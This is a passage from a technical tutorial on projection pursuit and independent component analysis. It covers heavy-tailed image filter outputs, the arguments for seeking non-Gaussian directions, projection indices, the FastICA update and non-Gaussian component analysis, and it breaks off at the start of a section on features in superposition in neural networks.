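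Baddeley argued in 1996 that we can learn little about the filters from the tails. Contrast varies across a photograph, so any filter whose weights sum to zero gives small outputs on clear sky and larger ones on leaves. The contrast of a patch acts like the factor r, and mixing patches of different contrast produces heavy tails in every direction. Even filters with random weights have heavy-tailed outputs, provided the weights sum to zero. Baddeley also objected that searching for the highest kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide, unlike those in the brain.

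Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four natural scenes. ICA models data as a linear mixture of independent sources and recovers them by seeking non-Gaussian directions. Most of the resulting filters responded to edges at a particular place and angle.

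| Filters | Average excess kurtosis of the outputs |
|---|---|
| ICA | 10.04 |
| Whitening filters, each centred on one pixel | 4.5 |
| Principal components | 3.74 |

The lower two rows support Baddeley, because both methods produce heavy tails though neither optimizes for them. The top row shows that ICA found something beyond this. Bell and Sejnowski accepted that their filters, mostly very thin edge detectors, partly confirmed Baddeley's prediction about width, but they thought it debatable whether such filters were unlike the brain's.

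Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, showed that scale mixtures accurately describe filter outputs on photographs, individually and jointly. They estimated the hidden scale from the image and normalised the outputs by it, which made the outputs approximately Gaussian.

Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) tested this more directly in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*. They took blocks of 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels, transformed them with ICA, and measured the kurtosis along many random directions. They did the same for two artificial data sets. The first kept the length of every block but gave it a random direction, so no direction was special. The second kept the histogram of every column but sampled the columns independently.

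If photographs were mixtures of independent sources, as ICA assumes, their random projections should become more Gaussian as the blocks grow. The projections of the artificial data with independent columns did, but those of the photographs did not. At every block size, the average kurtosis for photographs was close to that for the data with random directions, and well above that for the data with independent columns. The kurtosis also varied between directions slightly more than sampling error would explain. So photographs have some special directions, but most of their kurtosis comes from variation in length. This fits with Bethge's *Factorial coding of natural images* (2006), cited by Lyu and Simoncelli, which found that ICA filters remove surprisingly little more dependence than principal components do.

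### Random directions as the baseline

A direction with high kurtosis is therefore only notable if most other directions in the same data have less. In the cloud from the start of this section, an excess kurtosis of 0.75 is ordinary. In the unwhitened clusters, where −1.3 is typical, a Gaussian direction would be unusual. An analyst should project the data onto many random directions, after the same centring and whitening, and see where the candidate's kurtosis falls among theirs.

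Using the same data also removes some of the sampling error. Dümbgen and Zerial split the error in a projected histogram into two parts. The first is independent from one random direction to the next. The second is common to all directions, because every projection uses the same points with the same lengths, and it disappears only when all the points have the same length. If a sample happens to contain a few too many long points, for example, the tails will be too heavy in every direction. Comparing directions within the sample largely cancels this shared error, but comparing them with a theoretical curve does not.

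The baseline also allows a rough estimate of how much kurtosis belongs to the direction itself. Suppose a projection is r times some variable s, with r independent of s. The average fourth power, at variance 1, is then the product of E r⁴/(E r²)² and the corresponding value for s. Random directions have a Gaussian s, so their excess kurtosis K₀ gives the first factor as (K₀ + 3)/3. For a candidate with excess kurtosis K, the part due to s is

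3(K + 3)/(K₀ + 3) − 3

If we use Bell and Sejnowski's principal components in place of random directions, K₀ is 3.74 and K is 10.04, which leaves an excess kurtosis of 2.8 for the ICA filters. This estimate is approximate because K₀ and K are averages over many filters and contrast may depend on what a patch contains. But 2.8 is still clearly non-Gaussian, so both sides of the dispute were partly right.

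### Dividing each point by its length

The other option is to remove the variation in length before projecting. After centring and whitening, dividing each point by |x|/√d puts the cloud on a sphere of radius √d. In the two-scale cloud, this removes the mixture completely, and the average excess kurtosis falls from 0.75 to −6/(d+2), which is nearly zero when d is large. Whitening has to come first because otherwise the length depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. Dividing by length doesn't change the angles between points, so it can't remove the two clusters at ±20.

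Lyu and Simoncelli used a gentler method, radial Gaussianization, which rescales the points so that their lengths are distributed as in a standard Gaussian cloud, while keeping the order of the lengths. If the whitened cloud looks the same in every direction, the result is exactly Gaussian. They also showed that a simple model of visual neurons does almost the same thing by dividing each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. Iyer and Burge (2019) found that normalising each image separately gave model neurons approximately Gaussian responses across natural images.

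Dividing each point by its length discards the information in the lengths. In a photograph, length measures contrast, so a faint edge and a sharp one can end up as the same point. Division can also make independent columns dependent. Suppose one of 100 independent columns is zero 99% of the time and otherwise ±10, and the rest are standard Gaussian. A point has a squared length of about 199 when this column is active and about 99 when it is zero. Rescaling every point to length 10 therefore shrinks the ±10 to about ±7 and gives the other 99 columns about half the variance when this column is active that they have when it is zero.

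Lyu and Simoncelli found both effects in photographs. For pairs of filter outputs fewer than 16 pixels apart, radial Gaussianization removed nearly all the dependence, while ICA removed little more than principal component analysis did. Pairs farther apart were already closer to independent, and radial Gaussianization could make them more dependent.

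## Why look for directions that are not Gaussian?

A computer can search for interesting projections only after someone defines "interesting". Since the 1980s, the usual definition has been how far the distribution of the projected data is from a Gaussian. Statisticians defend this choice on several grounds, each of which depends on assumptions that real data can violate.

### From Kruskal to Huber

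J. B. Kruskal proposed in 1969, and again in 1972, that a computer could uncover clusters by optimising an "index of condensation" over linear transformations of the data. The name "projection pursuit" came out of work at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Friedman and Stuetzle recount in *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics* that the statistician John Tukey spent four months there in 1972 and designed PRIM-9, a program for viewing data in up to nine dimensions. Its users rotated a cloud of points on a screen to look for patterns, and got tired and frustrated when none appeared. Jerome Friedman and Tukey therefore added an algorithm that started from the current view and moved to the nearest maximum of an index. They published it in 1974 as *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*.

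Friedman and Tukey based their index on how people chose views by hand. Users tended to look for views in which many points lay very close together while the whole cloud stayed spread out, so the index multiplied a measure of overall spread by a measure of local crowding. In the discussion printed with *What is Projection Pursuit?* by Jones and Sibson (1987), Tukey explained that they had started from a particle-physics data set whose points lay near three joined rods, and that they wanted the views in which one rod collapsed into a compact pile.

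The method attracted little attention at first, perhaps partly because it was so ad hoc, as Jones and Sibson conjecture. In the early 1980s Peter Huber and M. C. Jones independently started instead from the least interesting projection, which they took to be the Gaussian, and looked for projections far from it. Most later indices have followed the same principle. Huber surveyed the field in *Projection Pursuit* (1985). According to *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit* (1995), Andrews, Gnanadesikan and Warner had already discussed searching for the most non-Gaussian directions in 1971, as part of finding transformations that make data more Gaussian.

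Tukey was never fully sympathetic to formalising projection pursuit. Friedman and Stuetzle write that he felt it distracted from the method's main purpose, which was to uncover interesting views of the data.

### Typicality

Under the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman, almost every direction gives a nearly Gaussian histogram, even if the data contain clusters. Huber used this to argue that Gaussian histograms are uninformative. A histogram with two clear humps is informative, because it would be very unlikely if the data had no structure.

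This reasoning applies to directions drawn at random. If someone chose a direction for a reason, the projection onto it may be Gaussian for a specific reason too, and not just because most projections are. Meckes had this case in mind in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*.

For example, suppose a table has 99 columns of independent fair coin flips and one column of standardised heights that is exactly Gaussian. Random projections have an average excess kurtosis of about −0.06, while the height column has 0. The heights are the only column that differs from the rest, but a search for the least Gaussian direction ranks them last. Even an analyst who looked for unusually Gaussian directions would need about 27,000 data points to tell 0 from −0.06 at two standard errors, since the standard error of the excess kurtosis is roughly √(24/N) for N data points.

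A direction can be rare without being important. Suppose a clerk records 1,000 heights in metres but enters one of them in millimetres. After standardisation, 999 values are practically identical and the last is more than 31 standard deviations away. The excess kurtosis is 995, the highest possible for any list of 1,000 numbers, so no real structure in the table could have a higher kurtosis than this typing error.

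Similar directions exist even in clean data. In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, Iain Johnstone imagined drawing 100 points from a standard Gaussian in 10 dimensions and projecting them onto the direction of one of them. That point lands about 3.2 from the centre, while the largest of the other 99 values is typically around 2.3. An analyst can make any of the points look like an outlier by projecting the data onto that point's direction.

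The typicality argument also implies that a Gaussian projection can be informative. If most projections of a data set look like a scale mixture of Gaussians, the informative ones are those that differ from the mixture, and a perfectly Gaussian projection may be one of them.

### Entropy

The entropy of a density f, with natural logarithms, is

h(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

The entropy of a distribution is high when the probability is spread out and low when it is concentrated in a few places. According to *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (Diaconis and Salzman, 2008), Huber considered a projection uninformative if it is unstructured or random, which he took to mean that it has high entropy. Among distributions with the same variance, those with high entropy are approximately Gaussian.

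The last step has a short proof. Let φ be the Gaussian density with the same mean μ and variance σ² as f. Its logarithm is

log φ(x) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

The average of −log φ(x) therefore depends only on the mean and variance of x. It equals ½ log(2πσ²) + ½ whether x comes from f or from φ, and in the second case it is by definition h(φ). Subtracting h(f) gives

h(φ) − h(f) = −∫ f log φ dx + ∫ f log f dx = −∫ f log(φ/f) dx

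Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the last integral is at most ∫ (φ − f) dx over the region where f is positive. Over that region, f integrates to 1 and φ to at most 1, so this bound is at most 0. Therefore h(φ) ≥ h(f), and because log t = t − 1 only at t = 1, the two entropies are equal only if f is the Gaussian φ.

At variance 1, the Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42, the Laplace distribution 1.35 and the uniform distribution 1.24. But the Gaussian has the highest entropy only because we fixed the variance. Among distributions on a fixed interval, the uniform has the highest entropy, and among distributions of positive variables with a fixed mean, the exponential does. Fixing the variance is natural after whitening, though fixing the range could also be reasonable if all the measurements lie between 0 and 100.

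The result also depends on the definition of entropy. An alternative called order-2 entropy is highest when ∫ f² dx is lowest. Jones and Sibson showed that the crowding term in Friedman and Tukey's index estimates this integral. Hodges and Lehmann showed that, among densities with variance 1, the integral is smallest for a parabola between −√5 and √5. Its value is 0.268 for the parabola and 0.282 for the Gaussian. On this analysis, the original index measured departure from a parabola, but Tukey rejected that as an account of the original procedure.

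In the same discussion, F. H. C. Marriott made the more basic objection that we learn little about the effect of maximising an index from knowing which distribution minimises it. Measured by entropy, for example, the uniform distribution is more than twice as far from the Gaussian as the Laplace is, but nobody would conclude that a flat histogram is twice as interesting. J. C. Gower also thought the uniform distribution was pretty uninteresting, and perhaps any distribution with a single peak.

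Jones and Sibson's own example supports Marriott. They applied their entropy index to six measurements on each of 74 flea beetles from three species, without using the species labels. With the smoothing they used, a Gaussian projection would have an entropy of about 1.50.

| Projection of the beetle data | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Best view found, which splits off one species | 1.32 |
| View that separates all three species | 1.43 |
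| View that Jones and Sibson called of little interest | 1.43 |

The view in the middle row came from a method that used the species labels. The search did not rank it above the dull view, because the dull view's lopsided split into two groups is further from the Gaussian than an even split into three. Projecting onto planes worked better. A search over planes with a different index separated the three species clearly, and its result closely resembled the best plane found with the labels.

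Jones and Sibson conceded in reply to Marriott that the procedure was dubious in general. They relied instead on typicality, arguing that high values of the index are exceptional because most projections lie close to its minimum. The entropy argument thus gives a precise measure of distance from the Gaussian, but it does not explain why that distance matters without the typicality argument.

### Redundancy

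Friedman and Stuetzle (1981) note in *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis* that classical multivariate analysis assumes Gaussian data, whose structure is completely described by the mean and covariance matrix. Principal component analysis already uses both. A search for non-Gaussian projections of Gaussian data finds nothing, and Stuetzle, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Projection Pursuit*, considers this a good thing because there is no further structure to find.

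Stuetzle uses an artificial example to show what principal components can miss. He takes two well-separated clusters in a plane, adds eight columns of Gaussian noise, and rotates the result in ten dimensions. The clusters are not visible in any of the 45 scatter plots of pairs of columns, or in the plot of the first two principal components, but a search for a non-Gaussian plane recovers them. In a real example, with six measurements on each of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes, the first two principal components separate the genuine notes from the forgeries. Projection pursuit also suggests that the forgeries fall into two groups, perhaps because they came from different sources.

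The redundancy argument applies to a Gaussian cloud, but a single Gaussian projection does not show that the cloud is Gaussian. For example, let X be a standard Gaussian variable, and let Y equal X or −X depending on the toss of a fair coin. Both columns are Gaussian, and their covariance is zero. But every point lies on one of two crossing lines, and the projection onto either diagonal is zero half the time and has an excess kurtosis of 3. An analyst who discarded both columns as redundant because each is Gaussian would lose all the data, including this structure.

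Whitening can also do harm. It stretches directions with little variance until they vary as much as the rest, and Gower warned that the extra scatter could hide clusters. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani added that outliers and clusters affect the covariance matrix, so they can distort the whitening unpredictably.

The information that the mean and covariance leave out may be trivial. For example, incomes in dollars are usually strongly skewed, while their logarithms are often much closer to Gaussian. A search for non-Gaussian directions would pick out a column of incomes but might miss a column of their logarithms, even though the two columns contain the same information.

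### Mixing

If a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables are separately, then looking for less Gaussian directions should recover the separate variables. This reasoning is the basis of independent component analysis. It makes non-Gaussian directions worth finding because it identifies them with the separate sources of the data.

Kurtosis makes the claim precise. Suppose the data are a linear mixture of d independent sources with variance 1 and excess kurtosis K₁, …, K_d. After whitening, the data differ from the sources only by a rotation, so projecting onto any direction gives a sum of the sources with weights u₁, …, u_d whose squares add up to 1. Its excess kurtosis is

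K₁u₁⁴ + … + K_d u_d⁴

If M is the largest of the |K_i|, the absolute value of this expression is at most M(u₁⁴ + … + u_d⁴). The sum in brackets is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when a single weight is ±1 and the others are zero. So if M is not zero, the direction with the largest excess kurtosis in absolute value is always a single source. Given a mixture of 100 fair coins, a perfect search would find one of the original coins.

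However, a mixture can be further from Gaussian than one of its parts. An equal mixture of a coin and a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of −0.5, which is closer to zero than the coin's −2 but further than the Gaussian's 0. The search finds the coin but cannot find the Gaussian the same way. If only one source is Gaussian, an analyst can still recover it by removing the others. Two or more Gaussian sources form a round cloud in which no direction stands out.

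The argument also assumes that independent sources exist. In the beetle data, the best directions separate species, and there is no reason to think that the six measurements are sums of independent non-Gaussian causes. In photographs, much of the kurtosis comes from contrast, which all the filters share. A search returns its most non-Gaussian direction in these cases, as it does for the coins, so finding one is not evidence that the data are a mixture of independent sources.

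### When the dull case is uniform

Diaconis and Salzman extended projection pursuit to categorical data, such as rankings or yes/no answers. Adding up coordinates often makes little sense for such data, so they replaced directions with partitions. A partition divides the possible outcomes into blocks of equal size, and the projection is the share of the data in each block.

Diaconis and Salzman's main example concerns the last five syllables of each sentence in several works of Plato. Each syllable is long or short, which gives 32 possible patterns. One partition separates the 16 patterns that end in a short syllable from the 16 that end in a long one. Diaconis and Salzman proved that, for most data sets, most partitions into large blocks divide the data nearly equally. For the *Republic*, their formula implies that a randomly chosen half of the patterns covers 50% of the sentences on average,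 with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. But only 36% of the sentences end in a short syllable, so that partition is unusual.

Here the uniform distribution takes the place of the Gaussian, since most projections look uniform and the uniform has the highest entropy of any distribution on a finite set. The mixing argument also has a counterpart. Diaconis and Salzman also split the patterns by whether the number of short syllables in certain positions is odd or even. If two syllables are independent and each is short 36% of the time, that number is even about 54% of the time, which is closer to an equal split than the 36/64 split for either syllable alone.

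The warning about rare directions also applies here. Suppose the data are pure noise, with every pattern equally likely, and there are many patterns with an average of 10 observations each. An analyst free to choose any half of the patterns can still find a half that holds about 62% of the data. Limiting the choice greatly reduces this risk. Patterns of 10 syllables have only 1,023 odd/even splits, and if the shares of the 1,024 patterns are drawn at random, then by Diaconis and Salzman's bound the chance that any of these splits is more lopsided than 60 to 40 is less than one in a million.

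Which distribution counts as dull thus depends on the kind of projection and on what the analyst holds fixed. The Gaussian suits linear projections of whitened data whose points have similar lengths, but it has no special status for syllables. Comparison with the uniform distribution drew Diaconis and Salzman's attention to the last syllable of the *Republic*, but they found the most useful pattern only after correcting for how often the syllable in each position was short. They divided the share of sentences with short syllables in both of two given positions by the share expected if the two were independent. For neighbouring positions in the *Republic* this ratio lies between 0.89 and 0.95, so neighbouring syllables tend to alternate. In the *Laws* it lies between 1.02 and 1.43, so they tend to match.

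Plato wrote the *Republic* early and the *Laws* late. Diaconis and Salzman compared the ratios and placed four other works between these two, in the order *Timaeus*, *Sophist*, *Politicus*, *Philebus*, which agrees with the standard chronology. Four works can be ordered in 24 ways, so luck alone would seldom produce this agreement, although they chose the method of comparison after looking at the data. Like whitening a cloud of points, the correction to the syllable data removed what simpler summaries had already shown, so the search could then measure departures from what was left.

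## How does the search work, and what does its measure miss?

Projection pursuit scores directions with a projection index and moves towards higher scores. Scrucca and Serafini (2019), in *Projection pursuit based on Gaussian mixtures and evolutionary algorithms*, divide the procedure into four steps: transform the data, choose an index, choose how many dimensions to project onto, and maximise the index numerically. To find another view, an analyst removes the structure found so far and searches again.

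### The procedure

The transformation is usually centring followed by whitening. Whitening can obscure structure, which *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit* illustrates with points on the surface of a short, wide tube. Whitening lengthens the tube and makes the hole through it harder to see. Scrucca and Serafini instead fit a mixture of Gaussians to data that are centred but not whitened, then derive the density of any projection directly from the mixture.

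The search starts from a direction u and computes how the index changes as u tilts. It tilts u in the way that raises the index fastest, rescales it to length 1, and repeats until the index stops rising. The result is a local maximum, a direction that scores higher than its neighbours but not necessarily higher than every other direction. Jones and Sibson wanted to collect these maxima because each might show something different, although local maxima are a nuisance in most optimisation problems. They started searches from the principal components and from random directions, and found that the same few maxima kept recurring.

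To avoid finding the same direction twice, the analyst can restrict the next search to directions at right angles to it, but this can miss structure. For example, if a whitened plane contains three equal clusters, the three directions that each split off one cluster are 60 degrees apart, so a right-angle search can find only one of them. If a view shows clusters, the analyst can instead divide the data and search each cluster separately, as Stuetzle suggests in *Projection Pursuit*. The analyst can also replace the values projected onto u, the direction already found, with Gaussian values in the same order, leaving the data unchanged at right angles to u. The old direction then scores zero, and the next search can cover all directions.

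### Two clusters and a wide Gaussian

In one example, the data have two independent coordinates. The first is Gaussian with variance 9. The second is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.04, so the data form two clusters. Their centers are 2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the clusters barely overlap.

The second coordinate has variance 1.04, so principal component analysis picks the first coordinate, where the histogram is a plain bell curve. Now whiten the data by dividing the coordinates by 3 and √1.04. Gaussian noise adds nothing to the fourth cumulant, so the second coordinate keeps the coin's −2, and its excess kurtosis is −2/1.04² ≈ −1.85. The first coordinate has zero. A direction at angle θ from the first axis has weights cos θ and sin θ, so the rule for sums gives

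excess kurtosis = −1.85 · sin⁴θ

This is lowest at θ = 90°, the axis that separates the clusters. Minimising kurtosis therefore finds them.

Excess kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so the minimum would be in the same place without whitening, but it would be much harder to reach. At 30 degrees from the cluster axis, the excess kurtosis is −1.04 in the whitened data and only −0.12 in the original data. Whitening doesn't help near the Gaussian axis. At θ = 5° the excess kurtosis is about −0.0001, and the slope is so small that sampling error would hide it in any ordinary data set, which is one reason to start the search from several directions.

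### The FastICA update

FastICA is a faster way to climb, which Hyvärinen (1999), in *Fast and robust fixed-point algorithms for independent component analysis*, developed from a combination of projection pursuit and information theory. Choose a function G, such as z⁴/4, whose average over the projected data serves as the index, and let g be its derivative. With E for an average over the whitened data, each step computes

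**v = E[x · g(u·x)] − E[g′(u·x)] · u**

and replaces u with v/|v|.

The formula comes from Newton's method, so there is no step size to choose. At a maximum or minimum on the sphere, the gradient E[x g(u·x)] must be parallel to u, because otherwise tilting u would improve the index. Solving this condition by Newton's method would require inverting a d × d matrix at every step. FastICA approximates that matrix by a multiple of the identity, which is reasonable because whitened data have the identity as their covariance matrix.

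For kurtosis, g(z) = z³, and the average of g′ is 3 because every projection has variance 1. Suppose the whitened coordinates are independent with excess kurtosis K₁, …, K_d. When we expand (u·x)³ and multiply by x_i, every term with an odd power of some coordinate averages to zero. This leaves (K_i + 3)u_i³ + 3u_i(1 − u_i²), which equals K_i u_i³ + 3u_i. Subtracting 3u_i gives

v_i = K_i · u_i³

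In the two-cluster example K₁ is 0, so with unlimited data a single step lands exactly on the cluster axis from any start except the Gaussian axis. With 100 fair coins, each step cubes the ratio between any two weights. If the largest weight starts 10% bigger than the next, it is more than 2,000 times bigger after four steps.

The search converges to the source for which √|K_i|·|u_i| is largest at the start. Multiplying both sides of the update by √|K_i| shows why: each step cubes this quantity, up to a common factor, so the largest value outgrows the rest. A source with high kurtosis has an advantage, but the search can still converge to one with lower kurtosis that lies closer to the starting direction.

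### The main indices

When kurtosis is the index, minimising it finds flat histograms and evenly sized clusters, maximising it finds heavy tails, and maximising its square finds either.

Negentropy is how far a projection's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, which is the highest possible. Scrucca and Serafini note that shifting or rescaling the data doesn't change it. Computing it requires estimating the projection's density, usually with a smoothed histogram. Jones and Sibson suggest a smoothing width of N^(−0.2) for whitened data, which is 0.25 for 1,000 points. Too much smoothing erases interesting views, while too little leaves the user with many dull ones.

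The log-cosh contrast avoids estimating a density. It takes the average of log cosh(u·x) and subtracts 0.375, the average for a standard Gaussian. The search maximises the square of this difference as a rough substitute for negentropy, and the corresponding g in FastICA is tanh. But the best directions under such approximations need not have low entropy, and tanh gives spurious solutions for some distributions, according to earlier findings cited in *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024).

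Jones and Sibson's moment index is another approximation to negentropy:

(skewness² + excess kurtosis²/4) / 12

where skewness is the average third power of the standardised values. They derived it by expanding the density around the Gaussian and keeping the first two correction terms. A computer can calculate the third- and fourth-order averages of the columns once, and then score any direction without returning to the data. By their formula this saves work at d = 10 once there are about 100 points. But the number of fourth-order averages grows as d⁴/24, so at d = 1,000 it takes more than 42 million points.

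Friedman's index of 1987 first converts each projected value x to r = 2Φ(x) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. If the projection is Gaussian, r is uniform between −1 and 1. The index is the integrated squared difference between the density of r and the uniform density, approximated with the first few Legendre polynomials. Changing variables back to x turns this difference into

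∫ (f(x) − φ(x))² / (2φ(x)) dx

where f is the density of the projection and φ the standard Gaussian density. The division by φ gives the tails enormous weight, and for a Laplace distribution the integral is infinite. Stopping after a few polynomials keeps the index finite. Hall (1989), in *On Polynomial-Based Projection Indices for Exploratory Projection Pursuit*, showed that Friedman's approach can estimate the truly least Gaussian direction efficiently only if the data have extremely light tails, though it measures broad departures from the Gaussian quite generally. Hall's alternative uses Hermite functions and drops the division by φ.

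The 2-Wasserstein distance to the Gaussian measures how far the projected values would have to move to form a bell curve. In one dimension, it is the root mean square difference between the sorted values and the Gaussian values of the same rank. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, search for the direction that maximises this distance, then for the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. They prove that these directions lie mostly in the non-Gaussian part of the data if that part is sufficiently distinct and the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They leave finding the maximum efficiently as an open problem.

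Which distribution is least Gaussian depends on the index. All the distributions below have variance 1. The last row is a sample of 1,000 Gaussian values with one value changed to 10 and the sample then standardised again.

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Negentropy | Log-cosh gap | Moment index | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 0.07 | −0.036 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
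| Fair coin | −2 | infinite | 0.059 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| On with probability 0.21 | 0 | infinite | −0.007 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian with one outlier | 7.7 | 0.04 | −0.019 | 1.30 | 0.20 |

(Negentropy is infinite for a coin because exact spikes have no density. With noise of variance 0.04, as in the two-cluster example, it is 0.94. The value for the outlier treats it as a small smooth bump.)

One stray point in a thousand scores more than 15 times as high on the moment index as two perfectly separated clusters. A point at a large distance D from the centre adds about D⁴/N to the average fourth power, D³/N to the average third power, D²/N to the squared Wasserstein distance and D/N to the log-cosh average. In Friedman's index, each polynomial stays between −1 and 1, so one point can change its average by at most 2/N, however far away it lies. An outlier can also hide clusters from a search for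 low kurtosis. Recording one of 1,000 coin flips as 10 raises the excess kurtosis from −2 to about 6.

In the beetle data that Jones and Sibson analysed with their moment index, a plane that showed little except possible outliers scored 95% as high as the plane that separated the three species. Jones and Sibson preferred to report outliers and discard them if necessary, rather than design an index that ignores them.

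### Where an index is zero without a Gaussian

The fourth row of the table is a variable that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

which is −2 for a fair coin and large and positive when p is small. It passes through zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6, at p = (1 − √(1/3))/2 ≈ 0.211. Suppose the clusters in the two-dimensional example held 21% and 79% of the points instead of half each. With the same variances, they would be about 12 noise standard deviations apart, but the excess kurtosis would be zero in every direction. A search using kurtosis would have nothing to climb.

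The Wasserstein distance here is 0.76, more than for a fair coin, and negentropy is also higher, at 1.11 with noise of variance 0.04. The moment index can find the clusters because this variable is lopsided, with a skewness of √2. Friedman's index can too, once it includes the third polynomial. FastICA can also find them if g(z) = z² replaces the cube, since the update then multiplies the square of each weight by that source's skewness.

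The log-cosh contrast barely detects this variable. Its gap is −0.007, about an eighth the size of the coin's, and the gap reaches zero at p ≈ 0.225. This is a general weakness of indices that average one fixed function. If the gap is positive for some variables and negative for others, it must be zero for some variable in between, and that variable usually isn't Gaussian.

The moment index combines skewness and excess kurtosis, and both can be zero for a variable that is not Gaussian. For example, a variable that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise √3 or −√3 with equal probability has a moment index of zero, although its Wasserstein distance from the Gaussian is 0.52. Jones and Sibson didn't think this mattered much, because real data seldom have small third and fourth cumulants but large higher ones. However, in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, methods based on kurtosis alone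 could perform poorly even when only a few of the independent components had zero kurtosis.

One proposed index uses the projection's characteristic function, φ. For whitened data, its value at t is log|φ(t)|² + t², which is zero at every t only if the projection is Gaussian. The index needs only a finite variance, so it suits heavy-tailed data. But at a single t it can be zero for a non-Gaussian projection, as the log-cosh index can. At t = 1, it is zero for a two-valued variable that takes one value with probability about 0.26, so it is safer to use several values of t.

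An index can also be far from zero and still not help choose a direction. In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, J. C. Gower pointed out that whitening moves three equal clusters to the corners of an equilateral triangle, where the fourth moment is the same in every direction. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 throughout, so only skewness can distinguish the directions, and it is largest where one cluster separates from the other two.

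### Independent component analysis

ICA performs the same search but adds a model of where the data came from. In the notation of Forré, the observed vector is

X = AZ + μ

where the entries of Z are independent sources, A is an unknown mixing matrix and μ is a constant. Only X is observed. Nobody can recover the order or scale of the sources from X, because multiplying a source by 10 and dividing its column of A by 10 gives the same data.

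Under this model, when A is square and invertible, the sources correspond to orthogonal directions after whitening, and every local maximum of squared kurtosis is the direction of a source with non-zero kurtosis. Projection pursuit would find the same directions using the same whitened data and index, but we would interpret them only as views worth looking at, without assuming that they are sources.

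At most one source may be Gaussian. If two are, and both are scaled to variance 1, rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, and the data fit every such pair equally well. Non-Gaussian sources don't have this problem, because Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

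This argument requires the sources to be non-Gaussian but doesn't require their kurtosis to be non-zero, as Forré emphasises. Two independent sources that are each on with probability 0.21 are therefore fully identifiable. An ICA program that uses kurtosis as its index would still fail to find them, because their kurtosis is almost zero.

If Gaussian measurement noise is added after mixing, it enters the covariance matrix, and whitening no longer makes the source directions orthogonal in general. Forré proves that the sources' distributions are still identifiable, apart from order, scale and shift, if the columns of A are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. The noisy coin in the two-cluster example does contain such a part, so no amount of data could show whether its noise arose in the source or in the measurement.

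### Non-Gaussian component analysis

Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues (2005), in *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, drop the assumption that the interesting components are independent of one another. They assume that the data consist of a signal confined to m dimensions plus independent Gaussian noise, which may be as large as the signal. The density then has the form

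g(Tx) · φ_Γ(x)

where T maps the data to m dimensions, g is an unknown function and φ_Γ is a Gaussian density with covariance matrix Γ. The aim is to find the m-dimensional subspace that holds all the non-Gaussian structure, without singling out directions inside it.

Their method uses a property of the Gaussian density, φ′(z) = −zφ(z). If a whitened coordinate z is standard Gaussian and independent of the rest, integrating by parts gives E[z h(x)] = E[∂h/∂z] for any smooth function h that doesn't grow too fast. The vector

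β(h) = E[x h(x) − ∇h(x)]

therefore has no component along any Gaussian direction. Every choice of h yields a vector in the non-Gaussian subspace, apart from estimation error. If h(x) = g(u·x), with g now the function from FastICA, β(h) is exactly the FastICA update. This explains why one step was enough in the two-cluster example.

A single h can give a zero vector, as the cube does for a variable that is on with probability 0.21, so Blanchard and colleagues used 4,000 functions. These included tanh curves, sines and cosines, and cubes damped by a Gaussian factor to limit the effect of extreme values. For each function the algorithm:

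1. starts from a random direction and runs ten FastICA steps;
2. divides the resulting vector by its estimated error;
3. discards it if it is too short to distinguish from noise.

PCA on the remaining vectors then gives the m directions that span the estimated subspace. The user has to choose m in advance.

Blanchard and colleagues tested this on samples of 1,000 points with eight Gaussian dimensions and two non-Gaussian ones, repeating each test 100 times. They compared it with ordinary FastICA using either kurtosis or tanh, restarted ten times. In one data set, the two non-Gaussian coordinates had a density proportional to exp(−|x|), which is the same in every direction of their plane, so ICA has no correct pair of directions to find, although the plane is well defined. Tanh worked well on this heavy-tailed example, and kurtosis worked well on points spread evenly over a disc, apart from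 occasional runs that got stuck in poor local optima. Even 500 restarts barely reduced these failures.

The new method did about as well as the better index in each case, without anyone having to choose which index to use. Its clearest advantage came when one coordinate was Laplace and the other was uniform over an interval whose position depended on the first. Neither kurtosis nor tanh suited both coordinates, and the combined method had a significantly lower error than either.

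## Why would feature directions stand out when a network stores more features than dimensions?

Independent component analysis usually assumes there are no more sources than dimensions, so that whitening can put the source directions at right angles. Many researchers think that neural networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, in which case the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. A feature's direction should still give a less Gaussian histogram than a random direction, unless the features are too numerous or too uneven.

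### Features as directions

An activation is the vector of d numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, such as an image or a word in its context. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe activations as sums of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a reference to a particular famous person, that the network represents by a direction. If feature i has the unit direction f_i and the amplitude s_i, the activation is

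x = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

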